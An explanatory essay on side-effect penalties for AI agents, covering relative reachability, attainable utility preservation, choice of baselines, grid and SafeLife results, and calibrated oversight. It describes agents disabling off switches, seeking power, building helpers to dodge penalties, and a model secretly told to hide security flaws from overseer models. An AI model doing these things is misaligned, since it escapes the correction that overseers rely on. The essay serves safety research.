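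Every action moves some atoms, so the AI can't compare the two worlds atom by atom. Armstrong and Levinstein would give it a very long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If *V* is the full set of readings in a possible world *w*, then

*R* = max over *w* of |P(*V* | *X*) − P(*V* | ¬*X*)|

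Suppose the only variable is a river's flow at a bridge, which is either normal or low. With the AI off, the flow has a 95 percent chance of being normal. If the AI plans to take the water, the chance is 5 percent, so *R* is 0.9.

This formula fails when the list of variables is long. If 20 variables that behave like coin flips are added, each combination of readings has a probability below one in a million. The largest single difference is then also below one in a million, even though the river is just as dry. Adding up the differences over all combinations would avoid this problem, and Armstrong and Levinstein did allow for other versions of the formula.

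None of the readings on the list has to describe a person. The hope was that, with millions or billions of varied readings, an AI couldn't gain much power without disturbing some of them.

### Counting the futures still within reach

A different approach measures what the agent could still do after acting. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau, Kumar and colleagues (2018) wanted a penalty that would stop a robot from breaking a vase on its way across a room but let it break eggs for an omelette.

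Older methods rewarded an agent for being able to return to its starting point. An agent that has broken an egg can never return, so it gets the maximum penalty and loses nothing more by setting the kitchen on fire. *Relative reachability* instead averages over all states:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

The agent is in state *s*, and *s*′ is the baseline, the state it would otherwise have been in. |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state *x*. *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*, from 0 for never to 1 for certainly and without delay. (This *R* has nothing to do with Armstrong and Levinstein's.)

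Suppose a valley can be in ten states, and the agent could still bring about any of them later if it did nothing now. If it covers the valley in concrete, it can bring about only four, so the penalty is 6/10, ignoring delays. Felling one tree might rule out a single state, for a penalty of 1/10.

### A factory planner and a river

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a list of other goals. Their method is *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the agent loses points for changing how well it could achieve them:

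penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

score(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*)

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could get for auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and pursued that goal from then on. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, *r* is the reward for the task, and *λ* is the weight of the penalty. The scale is usually the sum of the *Q*ᵢ values for doing nothing, so that the units of the auxiliary goals don't matter.

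Suppose a factory planner considers diverting a river, which would raise its task score by 1. One auxiliary goal is to keep a basin downstream full, and the other is to run turbines at the factory. Each is worth 10 if the planner does nothing. If it diverts the river, the basin goal falls to 4 and the turbine goal rises to 13. The absolute changes of 6 and 3 add up to a penalty of 9. Dividing by the scale of 20 gives 0.45, and multiplying by a weight of 3 gives a loss of 1.35 points. That exceeds the gain of 1, so the planner doesn't divert the river.

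The penalty counts the rise from 10 to 13 against the plan, even though people wouldn't usually object to a machine that can do more for them. If it counted only the loss of 6, it would come to 0.9, which is too low to save the river.

Turner and colleagues penalized gains in an agent's ability to achieve goals, as well as losses, because escaping shutdown makes an agent better able to achieve almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Penalizing gains also discourages an agent from acquiring resources it has no immediate use for, since they would help it achieve many other goals. Turner later developed POWER, a measure of this general ability to achieve goals, and told the AXRP podcast that he began that work to find out why AUP worked.

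### What counts as doing nothing

A penalty based on how far the present differs from the starting state also penalizes changes the agent didn't cause. In one of Krakovna's test environments, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state can't be restored, so an agent under this penalty takes the sushi off the belt. An agent managing a river might likewise build a dam to stop a natural flood.

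The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would have been if the agent had never done anything. The customer eats in that world too, so the agent leaves him alone. But suppose the agent's job is to rescue a vase from the end of a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact one counts as a deviation. The agent collects its reward for the rescue, then puts the vase back on the belt to break. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave a version in which a machine cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

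AUP uses a *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing keeps it safe, so the agent has no reason to break it. To catch delayed effects, the agent also predicts what would happen if it acted once and then did nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and measures on a simple learning agent, with 10,000 training episodes and 20 repetitions for each combination. With the stepwise baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility worked well in the sushi task, the vase task and a task where the agent could permanently push a box into a corner.

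### Five small grids

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grids, each designed to test for a different side effect. The agent could shove a crate irreversibly into a corner, bump into a human pacing back and forth, disable its own off switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt, or block a pallet on its way to a human. Each episode lasted at most 20 steps, and the penalty had a weight of 0.67 and used 30 random auxiliary goals. The table lists which agents avoided the side effects.

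| Agent | Crate | Pacing human | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, penalizing only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP as proposed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

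The AUP agents in the table had a perfect model of the grid and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error, without planning, failed the off-switch test because it missed the delayed effect. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalised gains, so the result is stronger evidence for those two choices than for using auxiliary goals instead of lists of states.

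Of these tests, the one with the pacing human comes closest to protecting people whom a system doesn't represent as people. The agent had no concept of a person. Bumping into the human permanently removed a moving object from the grid, which changed how well the agent could achieve its random goals. In the crate test, five random goals were enough to discourage side effects. But the human's position was part of the grid's state, so the agent's goals could depend on it.

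A penalty weight *λ* above 1 made the agent useless, because it never reached the goal square. Reaching the square would have ended the episode and reduced the agent's ability to achieve every auxiliary goal to zero. The penalty would then have equalled the whole scale, giving the agent a negative score of 1 − *λ* for finishing.

### Living patterns in SafeLife

Those grids had a few dozen states each. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent earns points by building grey patterns or removing red ones. It can also destroy green patterns, which doesn't affect its reward. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have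 developed without the agent.

The experiments used a single auxiliary goal. A small neural network first learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the goal's reward without anyone specifying that green mattered. The table compares AUP with the same learning method without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
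|---|---|---|
| Building, easy levels | 28% | Higher |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Building, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building, with cells that appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting state, protected the green cells better in two of the tasks, where little moved unless the agent moved it. When cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

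The figures depend on the settings. In a separate set of runs on the easy levels, AUP's standard settings left just over half of the side effects rather than 28 percent. Side effects also tended to increase when the agents trained on a wider variety of levels, which is discouraging for using the method outside a game. When the researchers raised the penalty's weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

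### Setting the weight from observed harm

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by testing finished systems. It gives the example of ToolEmu, in which a language model imitates an agent's tools so that risky actions do no damage.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a penalty while the agent is working. They keep AUP's comparison with a cautious default but replace the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers, which can be smaller language models. The more each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for the default, the larger the penalty.

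They also adjust the weight as they go:

*λ*(next) = *λ* + *η* × (loss − *α*)

Here *α* is the rate of harm the operator will accept, and *η* sets the size of each adjustment. The loss is 1 if the last action did harm and 0 if it didn't. With *α* at 0.05 and *η* at 0.3, one harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel the increase from one harmful action, which keeps the rate of harm near one in twenty. Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss eventually settles at or below *α*, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the default does no harm.

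The researchers tested this on 300 real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three repairs for each, with different amounts of effort, and the quickest served as the default. Half the time, they secretly told Sonnet to hide a security flaw in the most thorough repair. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each reviewed the repairs alongside four random files from the project.

| Method | Flawed repairs chosen | Bugs fixed |
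|---|---|---|
| Always the quickest repair | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough repair | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rates of flawed repairs stay close to their targets, but the update rule would keep them there even if the overseers were poor judges. The overseers' quality affects how many bugs the system can fix at a given rate of flawed repairs. Without the overseers, picking the thorough repair at random one time in eleven and the quickest one otherwise would also result in choosing a flawed repair 5 percent of the time, and would fix about 13.5 percent of the bugs. With the overseers, the system fixed 14.3 percent, or about two more bugs out of 300.

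The method did better in a text adventure game with situations labeled for ethical violations. With a target of 15 percent, violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 percent, and the agent earned about as many points as it did without a penalty.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that somebody has to observe each loss, although the guarantee still holds with some noise and delay. They also say that the method is less suited to rare catastrophes, because it controls only a long-run average. A planner with a 5 percent target could ruin a river once in every twenty decisions and still meet it. The overseers in the game judged things like harm, honesty and fairness, so this version of the penalty also relies on models that contain a lot of information about people.

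### What the planner's model leaves out

Suppose the factory planner's world model contains water, land and electricity but not air. Burning cheap coal would raise the planner's task score by 1 and fill the valley with smoke. In its model, burning the coal leaves both auxiliary goals worth 10, so the penalty is zero and the planner burns it. Adding more auxiliary goals wouldn't help, because the planner would evaluate them all in the same model.

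*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) objects that existing impact measures need observable states, while advanced agents work in environments that nobody can fully observe. Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of variables partly answers this. The AI doesn't have to understand what a stock exchange is, because the variable can be the signal on a certain wire. Designers could add the reading from an air monitor in the same way, but they would have to think of including it.

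A penalty can also fail because it measures side effects in too much detail. Lindner and colleagues point out that weather and other chaotic processes respond to tiny disturbances, so an agent that can predict the consequences in detail will find that everything it does changes the world. The agent will then do nothing, unless the penalty's weight is set so low that it also permits real damage. They think coarser variables help only partly, since the weather affects those too.

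Turner suggested on AXRP that auxiliary goals should generally use the same kinds of variables as the main task. This makes sense for a household robot, whose task and possible accidents both involve furniture. But the steelworks planner's task concerns tonnes and megawatts, and auxiliary goals built from those variables could leave out the air people breathe.

AUP measures what the agent can do, so even a complete model wouldn't make it a measure of harm to people. Turner and colleagues showed in 2020 that AUP only lightly penalizes actions that are easy to reverse. If the planner can return the river to its bed at any time, diverting it for two weeks hardly changes the planner's abilities, but the town can't go two weeks without water.

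Filan raised this problem with Turner, who replied that a robot's options are much easier to specify than a person's. He argued that if people can still redirect the robot, its ability to do what they want puts some limit on how much they can lose. That reply doesn't help the town if it has no say over the planner.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise notes that AUP protects the agent's own options. Its proposal first limits harm to the people affected, then lets the system pursue its objective within that limit. This addresses the right problem, but it requires someone to represent those people or measure what happens to them.

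### Closing the door behind you

The stepwise baseline stops an agent from undoing its own good work, but it can also stop it from undoing harm. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent gets a penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't remove the penalty. Once the door is open, the baseline includes a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door.

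They returned to the inaction baseline and rewarded the agent for staying able to do possible future tasks. If chance plays no part, a task counts for

min(γ^*n*, γ^*n*′)

where *n* is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it, *n*′ is the number it would need if it had done nothing so far, and γ is the discount rate. If the customer eats the sushi by default, no task involving that sushi is possible in the world where the agent did nothing. Such a task counts for zero whatever the agent does, so it has no reason to grab the dish. Krakovna and colleagues proved that their method avoids this kind of interference when chance plays no part, and it also worked in their grids.

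The agent now closes the door, but it may also put the rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues suggested preventing this by rewarding every state in which the task is complete. Lindner and colleagues found three flaws in this proposal and considered the problem unsolved. The reward could be large enough to make the agent ignore damage that comes with success. Many tasks, such as running a factory, have no finished state. And an agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes has a new reason to avoid shutdown.

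Doing nothing can be a bad baseline for measuring side effects. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee on the seats, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. The same problem would arise with a planner that already runs a town's waterworks, because the town loses its water if the planner stops. Engineers could write a safe default for each such job, but that takes expert knowledge and isn't always possible.

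### A hundred factories and one helper

Suppose a hundred factories share the river, and each has its own planner. The first hundredth of the water is the most useful to a factory and adds 0.05 to its task score. Taking that much changes the planner's abilities a hundredth as much as taking the whole river would, so the penalty is 0.0135. Since the gain is larger than the penalty, each planner takes its hundredth. Together they use the whole river, although no single planner would have taken all of it.

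Armstrong and Levinstein saw that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggested making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but acknowledged that this addressed only one problem and that there might be more. It might stop AIs from conspiring, but I don't see how it would protect a river that several planners draw from, since each would still judge its share as if nobody else were taking water. A limit on the total water taken would be more direct, but the planners or their operators would have to agree on it.

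A single planner could also avoid AUP's penalty by building a helper. It might program the helper to divert the river, keep enough water in reserve for the planner to fill the basin, and give the planner no extra power for its turbines. Both auxiliary goals would still be worth 10, so the penalty would be zero while the helper took the town's water. No agent in the grids or SafeLife could plan this well, but a capable system searching for high scores might find this strategy.

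A penalty based on readings would do better here. The river would be lower at the bridge than if the planner had never been turned on, so *R* would be large no matter who dug the channel. But the AI calculates *R* from its own predictions, and Armstrong and Levinstein worried that an AI able to modify itself might change the part that makes those predictions.

### When the useful project is a large one

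A penalty that prevents a machine from taking a river may also prevent it from building a flood barrier. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalizes only negative effects, which leaves an agent freer to improve things. But if such a method measures effects by changes in the agent's abilities, it has the same weakness that appeared in the off-switch test, where agents that were penalized only for losses avoided being shut down.

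Armstrong and Levinstein looked for ways to get large benefits from low-impact machines. Suppose people want to deflect an asteroid with a laser. One AI calculates the horizontal aim and another the vertical, and each is designed to consider only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving the right number has little impact. But both AIs are actually on, so the laser hits. This works only if neither can find out about the other, which rules out robots that move around and observe their surroundings.

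They also suggested not penalizing the AI for the effects of a success that could have happened by chance. If people want to know which of a thousand shares will rise most, a random pick has one chance in a thousand of being right. The AI may raise that chance, but the world afterwards should otherwise resemble one in which the random pick was right. This gives people good advice without letting the AI rearrange the economy, provided the good outcome was reasonably likely without it.

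The simplest option is to lower the penalty's weight gradually until the machine does something useful. This seemed to work in the crate test. Armstrong and Levinstein thought this unsafe for a powerful AI, because a million small reductions might leave the AI doing nothing and the next might make it dangerous. The river example has such a jump at a weight of about 2.2, above which the planner leaves the river alone and below which it takes all the water.

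Turner no longer expects much from penalties as a defence against very capable systems. He wrote in his dissertation that he had no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. On AXRP, he said he was more hopeful about keeping ordinary robots from breaking things. Even if someone found a safe weight for a powerful system, he expected competition to push companies into lowering it. In the river example, the company would only have to lower its weight from 3 to 2 for the diversion to come out ahead by a tenth of a point.
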